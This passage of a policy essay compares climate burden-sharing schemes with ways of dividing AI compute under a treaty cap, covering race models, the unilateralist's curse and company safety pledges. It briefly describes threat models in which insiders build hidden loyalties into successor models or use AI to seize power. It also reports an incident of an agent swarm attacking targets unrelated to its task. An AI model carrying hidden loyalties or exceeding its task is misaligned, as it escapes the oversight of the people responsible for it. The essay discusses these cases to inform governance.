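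Baer and colleagues, who designed the GDRs scheme, think some form of trading may be inevitable and could be desirable within a fair system. But they worry that rich countries would buy allowances instead of making changes at home, and would then be tempted to default when allowances became expensive or scarce. In the compute example, if the selling countries decided to use their allowances themselves, the United States would have to switch off 3.4 million H100-equivalents or break the treaty.

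They also point out that buyers and sellers have very unequal power. A government might sell allowances that politically weak communities need without compensating them. They doubt that international cooperation would survive if rich countries were seen to be buying their way out of sacrifice.

### Restricting the market

The next table applies several restrictions to the example. It keeps the price at $35,000 per chip, although limits on buyers would probably lower it.

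| Rule | US use | World use | Sellers' yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted trade | 22.0 | 50.0 | $128 billion |
| Cancel allowances above recent use | 2.1 | 28.7 | None |
| Purchases of at most 2 percent of a buyer's own allowance | 2.15 | 28.9 | $1 billion |
| No country may use more than a quarter of the cap | 12.5 | 40.5 | $71 billion |
| Rich countries must cut use at home by at least the global percentage | 22.0 | 50.0 | $128 billion |

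Cancelling allowances above recent use, as governments did in Doha, would remove all the hot air. That was defensible for Ukraine, whose emissions had once been much higher. Under the same rule for compute, countries would lose allowances because they were poor, and a country with no AI chips would lose its whole share. A milder rule would let unused allowances expire at the end of each year, so countries would keep room to grow but couldn't build up a stock.

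Baer and colleagues suggest the rule in the last row to keep rich countries from buying their way out. It has no effect here because it would let the United States use 36 units, more than it could reach with the allowances on the market. A limit on each country's share of the cap works better and leaves the sellers with more than half their income, though it wouldn't stop allied countries from buying separately and pooling their compute.

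Leases would protect sellers from long contracts they came to regret. A treaty could limit every sale to one year and let the seller require that the allowance be used only for inference. The restriction on use matters more than the length of the lease, because a buyer that trains a model keeps the model after the allowance returns to the seller.

A price floor would protect sellers from the price collapse that Kyoto's sellers suffered. It would also tighten the cap, since allowances that nobody wanted at the minimum price would stay unused. But it would hardly deter a government willing to pay far more than the minimum for a strategic lead.

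Auctions would give an international body the most control. It would sell all 50 units and divide the proceeds equally per person. It could exclude developers that failed safety inspections, limit how much any country bought, and sell training and inference allowances separately. Baer and colleagues like auctions because polluters have less opportunity to lobby for free allowances. At the same price as before, the rest of the world would receive $236 billion and pay $108 billion for its own 18 units, so it would still gain $128 billion.

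An auction would be harder on clinics and schools, which would have to pay before they received anything, so any reserve for basic needs should stay outside it. An auction would also weaken poor countries' bargaining position, because instead of owning allowances they could refuse to sell, they would be owed payments and have to rely on the international body to keep making them.

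## Checking whether wider distribution raises the risk of catastrophe

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so climate negotiators can argue about fair shares without worrying that a fairer division will do more damage. But a fairer division of AI compute could be more dangerous, even with the same world total, if each additional developer brings some risk of its own, as in the formula for a risk budget. Under the illustrative cap of 50 units, equal shares per person would give about 50 countries enough compute for a frontier training run and the experiments around it, whereas nearly all frontier training now takes place in two.

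### Racing with more competitors

Developers also respond to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

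A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

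s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. A team in a larger field is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

The table gives the results of the model's formulas at full enmity. Cutting corners can easily decide the race when µ is 2, but skill matters much more when µ is 10.

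| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters most and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only unskilled teams take chances, and an unskilled team rarely beats four others. Enmity also matters a lot, since halving it would lower the 60 percent in the first row to 20 percent.

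Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous in this model, which would be a problem for a treaty because inspections reveal how advanced each country is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces the assumption that the highest score always wins with one that lets luck play a part. In that version, unless small leads are decisive, states are safer on average if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close and cut precautions to win.

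Equal shares would narrow the gaps between countries, which could be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, finds that a state that is behind often holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up, though this result applies only to moderately hostile rivals and to states that are not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model in which a wide gap raises the risk between bitter enemies but lowers it between milder ones. So race theory doesn't settle whether a smaller American lead over China would be safer.

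In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The exact figures depend on assumptions about the danger and the commercial prize. Each added company also brings its own compute, whereas a cap would divide a fixed amount. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is closer to a cap because its firms share a fixed pool of resources. They compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. When the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if anyone reaches AGI.

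An essay in Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line, and that racing ahead often helps rivals because they copy the leader. If that is right, the prize for coming first is smaller than these models assume, and so is the temptation to cut corners. But governments may race anyway if they wrongly believe the prize is large, so the objection is only partly reassuring.

### One mistaken developer is enough

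Spreading frontier training could be dangerous even if nobody wanted to win a race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but sometimes misjudge what that is. Suppose several laboratories could each release a model that would do more harm than good. It takes only one that is too optimistic for the world to get the model. If each of *N* laboratories has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, and their mistakes are independent, then

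probability that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If *p* is 5 percent, the result is 23 percent for five laboratories and 64 percent for twenty. It would be 92 percent for the 50 countries that could train a frontier model under equal shares.

Australia's rabbits are a real example. Many landowners could have introduced them, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 to hunt. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

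Independence is a strong assumption for AI, because developers that use the same safety tests can all make the same mistake. If the twenty developers relied on four independent assessments, the probability would be 19 percent. The formula also assumes that every developer is equally careful. If one of the twenty went ahead half the time, and the others made independent mistakes at the usual rate, the probability would rise to 81 percent.

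One remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for those able to act to hold a majority vote and accept the result. If five laboratories needed three votes before any of them could go ahead, the probability of a wrong decision would fall from 23 percent to about 0.1 percent. A treaty could therefore involve many countries in decisions about frontier AI without making it more dangerous, as long as none could go ahead alone.

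Giving every country a veto reverses the problem. If each of twenty countries had a 5 percent chance of wrongly blocking a good proposal, the proposal would fail 64 percent of the time. That may be acceptable for proposals to loosen a limit on AI, but it would be dangerous if the world needed to tighten the limit quickly.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice, because people who defied the majority often turned out to be right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, draws on this concession to defend acting alone. Its argument is much weaker for catastrophic AI, because people could learn from most past mistakes and correct them.

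### What can go wrong with very few developers

Having fewer developers may not always be safer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why having only one could be disastrous. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that outperformed top human experts, with robots to do physical work, could replace all of them.

A head of state could then demand military robots that obey him even when his orders are illegal. The chief executive of an AI company could have its AI researchers build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would pass that loyalty on to their successors. A few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack military equipment or plan a takeover. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

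Forethought considers the risk of a coup "significantly higher" when there is only one frontier project, but still serious when there are several. A coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually give its organisers control over much of the world. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

Honest mistakes are also harder to catch when nobody else can build comparable systems. Suppose a developer's own tests miss a fatal flaw 10 percent of the time. If two rivals also examined the model, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the flaw, everyone would miss it only 2.5 percent of the time. Rivals have good reason to look, since exposing a competitor's unsafe model may win them customers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), on balancing power in the age of AI, also warns that too much centralisation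 creates "brittle single points of failure".

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these dangers against those of racing. Merging all Western projects would end the competition among them but might make China speed up. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but also a more tempting target. Its creators could add checks on its power, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear and guesses that one project would be worse.

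Countries left out of frontier training would also have reason to evade the agreement or leave it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and bars all other members from acquiring them. India refused to join such an unequal arrangement, and in 1974 it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, the treaty has about 190 members, so an unequal agreement can last for decades if most countries think they gain from it.

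A country could exploit leaving an AI treaty much more quickly. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 12 days at full speed. In his August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett thinks the remaining members might manage a few such countries through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. But he warns that if enough chips were hidden in uncooperative countries, tracking could become infeasible.

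### Spreading compute, frontier training and access

Much of the disagreement about whether to spread AI comes from treating compute, frontier training and access to models as the same thing.

The race model and the unilateralist's curse are mainly about frontier training. If fifty countries had their own frontier programmes, each could join the race and make a fatal mistake. Giving more compute to a clinic in Malawi that runs a finished model to read X-rays doesn't add a racer, because the clinic isn't competing to build the next model.

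Spreading chips is dangerous mainly because their owners might switch to training frontier models. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, where governments can find it. He suggests limiting how many chips small buyers can buy directly and offering them remote access instead. That would let many people use compute without scattering the hardware, but whoever controlled the data centres could cut them off, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June. Regional data centres under joint inspection would be a reasonable compromise, because inspectors could watch a few dozen sites and no single government could switch off all of them.

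Dividing compute also has a safety advantage, because it limits the size of the largest training run. One developer could put the whole cap, about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, into one run, whereas fifty developers with equal shares could each use only about 5.4 × 10²⁷. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the smaller run would produce a model about two years behind the larger one. A limit on the size of each training run would bring the same benefit without creating fifty frontier developers.

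Giving more countries access to AI models is safer than giving them the ability to train their own, as long as the supplier runs the model and can block dangerous users. If the supplier publishes the weights instead, the unilateralist's curse applies, because one developer makes that decision for the whole world. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model has been deleted, even if its owners did delete them all.

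Fear of concentrated power is a stronger reason to give many groups access to frontier AI than to have many countries train it. A coup is harder when courts, opposition parties and other countries have systems as good as the plotters'. They don't need to train these systems themselves if they can get them from a supplier the plotters don't control.

Sharing research can even slow a race. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish.

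### Comparing four arrangements

The table compares four ways of organising frontier training. The third column assumes that each decision-maker has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly going ahead.

| Arrangement | Racing | Chance of a wrong go-ahead | Abuse of power | Countries left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | None, unless a hidden rival appears | 5% | Most likely, because nobody else has comparable systems | Strong reason to evade or leave |
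| Two rivals | Severe if they are hostile and small leads matter | 10% | Each limits the other's power abroad, but a coup at home is still possible | Strong reason, except for allies with good access |
| Joint project | Little among members, though outsiders may race | 0.1% if three of five members must agree | Less likely if no member can act alone | Less reason if they share the benefits |
| Twenty national projects | Severe, unless a limit restrains all of them | 64% | Least likely worldwide, though governments could still abuse power at home | Little reason |

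The joint project looks safe in theory, but the 0.1 percent figure depends on members judging independently and having real votes. If one member held a majority of the votes, ordinary decisions would be no safer than with one developer. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a plan for a joint project, but its author has since become more hesitant about whether the world needs one.

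Two rivals may also cooperate more than the race model implies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes an argument that the competition is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather pause if it could be confident that the other would too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes one way two firms could cooperate. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until that research or its rival catches up. Cooperation may be harder among twenty countries, because each would have to trust nineteen others.

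A simple calculation shows how the best number of developers depends on the sizes of the two dangers. Suppose each developer adds a risk *a* of an accident, while the risk that somebody seizes power is *b* with one developer and falls in proportion as the number *n* grows. For small risks,

total risk ≈ a × n + b ÷ n

which is lowest when *n* is the square root of *b* ÷ *a*. If *a* is 1 percent and *b* is 10 percent, three developers are best, with a total risk of about 6 percent. One developer would give 11 percent and twenty about 20 percent. If *a* is only 0.1 percent, the best number is ten. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either risk or shown that the danger of a coup falls this way. But unless one danger is far larger than the other, both extremes are probably mistakes.

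### Whether safety justifies unequal shares

I think safety justifies keeping the number of frontier developers small. But it is a much weaker reason for giving a few countries most of the world's compute, because frontier training runs would use only a small part of the illustrative cap.

Suppose a treaty licensed ten frontier runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, each with nine times as much compute for experiments. The total would be 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which would take about 2 of the 50 units if the chips ran at full speed and perhaps 5 in practice. Governments could divide the other 45 units equally per person without licensing another frontier developer. The United States would get 1.9 of them, plus whatever its licensed developers used. Companies would ask for more, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used the 45 units for frontier training. Governments that couldn't enforce this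 would have a better argument for unequal shares, but keeping the chips in jointly inspected data centres would weaken that argument.

The safety argument also doesn't determine which countries should hold the licences. The United States and China are the practical candidates because no agreement would work without them, and Barnett expects a deal to be harder to reach if more countries become important in AI. These reasons concern bargaining power, and being first in AI wouldn't entitle either country to a licence. A treaty could also license a joint project on neutral territory.

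### What the holders of the larger share would owe

Countries that gave up frontier training for everyone's safety would make a sacrifice that also benefits the countries that kept it. They would still face the danger from other people's training runs. On Hansson's view of risk, exposing them to that danger is acceptable only if the whole arrangement works to their advantage. The least the licence holders could offer them is guaranteed access to the models, on terms the holders couldn't change during a dispute.

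They would also owe the others a say in when to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues ask who should vote when only a few can act but millions would feel the effects. Limiting the vote to those with the capacity to act can skew the result, since it excludes people who chose not to develop something they thought was a bad idea. A country that gave up frontier training would be in that position. Giving it a vote would make the decision fairer and probably more cautious.

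Having fewer developers makes a coup easier, so licence holders would have to accept more scrutiny than they do now. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, rules requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and sharing advanced capabilities with several independent groups. Experts from countries without licences should take part in the audits, because a government that ordered a hidden loyalty is unlikely to look hard for it.

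Money is simpler to promise. Forethought's plan for a joint project reserves 10 percent of the equity for all countries that follow the rules, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion a year, India would receive about $9 billion, or roughly $6 per person, and Luxembourg about $260 million, or almost $400 per person. Dividing the whole 10 percent by population would give everyone about $12, which would be fairer but would give small countries less reason to join.

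Under the plan, members also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people at home. Waiting until the technology exists to make these promises would be risky. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes that after a very fast takeoff, the first project to build AGI would be free to choose whether to give power back to others.

The five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline, and all five still have their weapons more than half a century later. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting every frontier licence expire after two years unless a majority of the members, including those without licences, voted to renew it. Licence holders could still refuse to stop, but they would then be breaking the treaty.

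## Fixing shares by formula or by national pledges

Whichever division governments preferred, they would need a procedure for turning it into national commitments. Climate negotiators have tried two, neither of which relies on a formula. In the Kyoto Protocol they bargained over binding targets for industrialised countries, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 they let each country set its own target.

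### Binding targets under Kyoto

Under Kyoto's first targets, the European Union had to cut its emissions by 8 percent from 1990 levels, the United States by 7 percent and Japan by 6 percent, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8 percent and Iceland by 10 percent. Brazil had proposed dividing the cuts by how much warming each industrialised country had caused, but negotiators sent that idea to a technical body for study and bargained over the percentages instead. Developing countries had no targets because governments had agreed in 1995 to exempt them from that round.

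Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target would have 1.3 times the excess deducted from its allowance for the next period. It could escape this penalty by leaving. Canada left in 2011, and its government said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The United States never joined. Months before the Kyoto conference, its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound Americans without also binding developing countries. The countries that stayed met their targets, with help from surplus allowances and credits, but by the second period the protocol limited only about 15 percent of the world's emissions.

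### Self-set pledges under Paris

Under the Paris Agreement, each country must submit a pledge every five years. It decides for itself what to promise, but each pledge should go further than the last. Governments report on their progress every two years. Experts review the reports and other governments can ask questions, but there is no penalty for missing a pledge.

Participation in the Paris Agreement is very high. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November climate conference in Turkey, counts 167 parties with new pledges and 140 that have filed their first progress report. The draft also credits the agreement with lowering expected warming, from more than 4 °C in some earlier projections to around 2.6 °C if countries fully implement their current plans.

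Cheap solar and wind power explain part of that improvement. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent analysts at Climate Action Tracker, also projects 2.6 °C of warming if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, but finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years. Current policies would lead to 2.7 °C.

Two UN bodies measured the remaining gap in October 2026, using different methods. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measured cuts from 2025 levels, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. The UN climate secretariat added up 154 pledges and measured cuts from 2019 levels. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports its figures.

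| | Goal | Cut by 2035 if countries keep their pledges | Cut needed by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, from 2025 levels | Back to 1.5 °C by 2100, after a peak of 1.7–1.8 °C | 11–15% | 45% |
| UNEP, from 2025 levels | Below 2 °C | 11–15% | 24% |
| Climate secretariat, from 2019 levels | 1.5 °C | 6–9% | 60% |
| Climate secretariat, from 2019 levels | Below 2 °C | 6–9% | 37% |

The secretariat's estimate was 10 percent a year earlier. It fell partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement again.

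The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes for the 1.5 °C goal and 6 billion tonnes for 2 °C, compared with current emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The 1.5 °C gap would have been 25 billion tonnes if UNEP had kept last year's path to that goal. UNEP drew a new path because the old one assumed that cuts began in 2020 and is now out of reach.

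### Why no formula was adopted

The climate conference has never agreed on voting rules, so it decides by consensus, and any large country that would lose under a formula can block its adoption. Every formula would make at least one large country lose. Equal shares per person would have required drastic American cuts, and grandfathering, which bases shares on past emissions, would have held India to a fraction of American emissions per person.

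When there is a global limit, stating a target for some countries can reveal what is left for the others. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, rich countries wanted the agreement to include goals of halving world emissions by 2050 and cutting their own by 80 percent. China opposed including either number, although the 80 percent target would have bound only rich countries. Subtracting rich countries' emissions under that target from the world total would have given the limit on developing countries.

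Negotiators also avoided binding targets in the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without a Senate vote. On the last day of negotiations, the American delegation found a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts, and would not accept the text until "shall" was changed to "should".

Governments have adopted formulas where they already shared strong institutions. The EU sets its members' 2030 emissions targets for sectors such as transport and buildings mainly by income per person, from a 10 percent cut for Bulgaria to 50 percent for the richest members. It has courts that can enforce those targets and a common budget that can help members meet them, both of which a compute treaty would lack at the start.

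The Paris Agreement instead refers to equity and to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", in the light of national circumstances. Each government can read its preferred formula into this phrase, which is probably why they all signed the agreement. November's draft repeats the phrase.

### Formulas as a way of marking pledges

Governments would not adopt formulas for setting their climate pledges, but outside analysts use those formulas to judge the pledges. The Paris Agreement's rules require each government to explain why it considers its pledge fair. Many cite their small share of world emissions, an argument that nearly every country could make.

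The GDRs scheme is still used in this role. Its designers used it to build a Pledge Scorecard, which compares each country's pledge with its share of the global effort under the responsibility and capacity index. Greenhouse Development Rights explains that the designers don't claim to produce a single correct allocation. They put numbers on three principles in the 1992 UN climate convention: precaution, differentiated responsibility, and a right to sustainable development. Climate Action Tracker also rates targets for fairness, using a range of results from many published formulas.

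Such ratings can show things that a simple total of tonnes does not. According to the Civil Society Equity Review, even an American pledge to stop emitting altogether would meet at most 60 percent of the country's fair share for 2035, and the country would have to meet the rest by paying for cuts abroad.

The rating depends heavily on the formula, and would depend on it even more for compute. Suppose that under the illustrative cap of 50 units, the United States pledged to cut its use from 72 units to 50.

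| Formula | Fair American cut (units) | How much of it the pledge would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and capacity index | 25.4 | 87% |
| Every country halves its use | 36 | 61% |
| Equal shares per person | 69.9 | 31% |

The US government could call the pledge nearly fair, citing a formula that campaigners for poor countries designed, even though the pledge would use up the entire global cap.

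### Total effort and the weakest link

The case for voluntary pledges also depends on whether a partial success is worth having. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the island is only as safe as its least careful citizen makes it. For other public goods, everyone's contributions add up. If *q* is what each of *n* participants contributes, then

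total effort: protection = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

weakest link: protection = the smallest of q₁, q₂, …, qₙ

Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* applied the distinction to treaties. Cutting emissions depends on total effort. If ten countries each emit 4 billion tonnes and nine of them halve their emissions, the world still gets 90 percent of the cut that all ten would have made. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because every country had to keep vaccinating for as long as the virus was spreading anywhere. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

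A compute budget is closer to the emissions case, because the damage a country does by breaking its promise is proportional to how much compute it uses. Suppose every country in the 100-unit example promises to halve its use. The world then uses 50.5 units instead of 50 if a country that uses a single unit breaks its promise, and 86 if the United States does.

The effectiveness of a ceiling on the size of training runs depends mostly on the country with the loosest limit. Suppose five countries set their own ceilings at 10²⁴, 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The world's effective ceiling is 10²⁷, and the other four countries' restraint makes little difference. Even a country with a small share of the world's compute can undermine the limit. A country with 100,000 H100s has only about 0.6 percent of the world's AI compute, but that is enough for a frontier run, whereas a country with the same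 share of the world's carbon emissions can barely affect the climate.

The comparison with smallpox goes too far in one respect, because a single forbidden training run may do no harm. If each run had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, fifty defectors doing one run each would create a risk of about 40 percent. Persuading 49 of them to hold back would cut that risk to 1 percent.

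How much one defector matters depends on how reckless it is. Take the earlier example of twenty developers whose combined risk is about 2 percent a year. If one of them becomes ten times as dangerous, the total rises to only 2.9 percent, much as total emissions would if one emitter increased its output tenfold. If that developer's risk rises to 50 percent, the total is 51 percent, nearly all of it from that developer. A developer's share of the world's compute doesn't limit the danger it can create in the way that a country's emissions limit the harm it can do by breaking a climate pledge.

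AI limits also differ from smallpox eradication because a country that trains past a ceiling while its rivals hold back may gain a lead. Eradication was manageable because no government gained anything by keeping the virus, so the others mainly had to help the last few countries vaccinate. Barrett classes promises not to do something separately, as mutual restraint, where the temptation to cheat can be strong. A ceiling on training runs is therefore a weakest-link good, which one country can undermine, and countries also have a strong reason to break it.

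An agreement to cap AI compute needs fewer participants than a climate treaty. Only governments with enough chips on their territory for a frontier training run could break the cap, and for now there are very few of them. But those few need the same limit, and letting each set its own pledge is a poor way to achieve that.

### The pledges AI companies have made

Almost all the existing promises come from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an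 external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Reuters reported on 3 December that they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord has no legal force, though its text mentions that laws might eventually follow. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were already accepting responsibility.

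Amodei's own proposals go further. He worries that AI now helps to build its successors, and he cites an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, and thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce such risks.

Anthropic promised to take the first of Amodei's three steps, embedded evaluators, on its own, and he reports that it had begun working with evaluators by November. Joint limits for companies in democracies are harder, partly because rivals that agree to slow down may break competition law, so he wants governments to support such limits.

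| | Who sets the limit | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Governments together, for industrialised countries | UN review teams | A larger cut in the next period |
| Paris | Each government for itself | UN review teams and other governments | Questions and criticism |
| White House Accord | Nobody, since it sets controls rather than limits | Auditors that the companies hire | No legal penalty |
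| Amodei's plan | Companies and democratic governments, then rival governments if possible | Evaluators inside the companies | Whatever future laws provide |

The Accord is stricter than the Paris Agreement because outsiders examine the organisations making the pledges. But it is much weaker because it sets no global goal, so nobody can calculate the gap between the pledges and what safety requires.

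Amodei expects good practice to spread through a "race to the top". He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that rivals then take more interest in it. The Paris Agreement was similarly based on the hope that ambitious pledges would encourage others. The method works best when rivals lose little by following the leader. A rival can copy an audit while giving up little, but if Anthropic stopped training larger models, many rivals would gain by continuing to train them.

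Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes others to race too. But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum standard that individual states may exceed. A minimum standard is the right form for a weakest-link problem, where the lowest standard matters most.

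Pachocki's common limits come closest to what such a problem requires, because every company would hold at the same level. But because the limits would be voluntary, they would restrain only the companies that promised to follow them. If American companies held at their present level for six months and Moonshot, which is about three months behind, kept its pace, a Chinese model would lead for about the last three months. A company might therefore promise to hold only if every developer near the frontier also does. Some countries' climate pledges also depend on conditions, usually money from abroad, and meeting those conditions would raise the cut in global emissions from 6 to 9 percent.

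### Governments without a seat

All six companies behind the Accord are American. No Chinese or European developer signed it, and the United States was the only government that did. People elsewhere, such as a farmer in Malawi, would share the danger if the auditors missed something, but nobody represented them in the negotiations.

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, the United States offered allies what it called sovereign AI technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises a speech by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who rejected global governance and told countries to pursue "real AI sovereignty" instead. The same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States opposed, to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel can assess risks, much as the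 IPCC does for climate, but it cannot set limits.

India made wider access to AI resources a main theme of the summit it hosted. China has presented itself at the UN as a defender of developing countries' access, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. No global compute cap exists, and neither government has asked for a share of one. Both fought for years to keep climate limits from holding back their development, and they would probably resist a cap that froze compute use at current levels.

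African governments set out their position in a continental AI strategy that the African Union adopted in 2024. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), the strategy covers infrastructure, skills, risk and cooperation, and treats the gap in access to AI as a risk in its own right. It also lists dangers that American frameworks rarely mention, such as electronic waste, data centres' use of water, and the loss of local knowledge. The strategy isn't binding. About 13 African countries had their own strategies or draft policies by July 2025.

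The urgent problem for these countries is too little AI, since only 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet. A limit on frontier training would barely affect them now, but they have reason to worry about precedent. Okolo and Raji point out that the EU's AI law and the OECD's AI principles are spreading even though most of these countries had no part in writing them.

A right to develop would give developing countries a legal argument, but AI has no equivalent of the UN climate convention, which says that countries "have a right to, and should, promote sustainable development". When the UN General Assembly declared a general right to development in 1986, the United States cast the only vote against.

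### A binding ceiling with pledged contributions

Governments could use binding rules where one defector can undo everyone else's work, and pledges where every contribution helps. Every country able to train a frontier model would accept the same binding limit on the compute used in any one training run. Each government would also pledge money for inspectors, safety research or access to models, and raise its pledge every few years.

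The difference matters when countries fall short. If suppliers delivered only half of the inference quota in the earlier example, people would each get about 475 tokens a day, disappointing but still useful. But the world might get very little protection from a run ceiling if only half of the countries able to break it observed it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a similar structure. Its limits are binding, developing countries had about ten more years to meet them, and a fund pays their extra costs. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Every UN member eventually joined. Ozone was an easier problem because a few companies made the chemicals and soon had substitutes to sell.

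The fund sets rich countries' contributions using the scale that the UN uses for its own budget, rather than relying on pledges alone. Purely voluntary climate finance has a worse record. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year by 2020, and reached that amount only in 2022. Governments have also repeatedly accepted formulas for dividing costs, even when they refused them for dividing emissions. An AI treaty should therefore use a formula, perhaps the responsibility and capacity index, to set each country's minimum payment, and use pledges only for amounts above it.

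Governments would also want to know that their rivals were bound before they were. Kyoto took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The same percentage would be a poor test for compute, because the United States has 72 percent and could meet it alone. All countries except China together have 90 percent, so only a threshold above that would guarantee that China had joined.

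Naming the countries that must ratify would be simpler, but the list has to be short. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Several still haven't, including the United States, China and India. For a run ceiling, the list could begin with the United States and China alone.

### A small club that others can join

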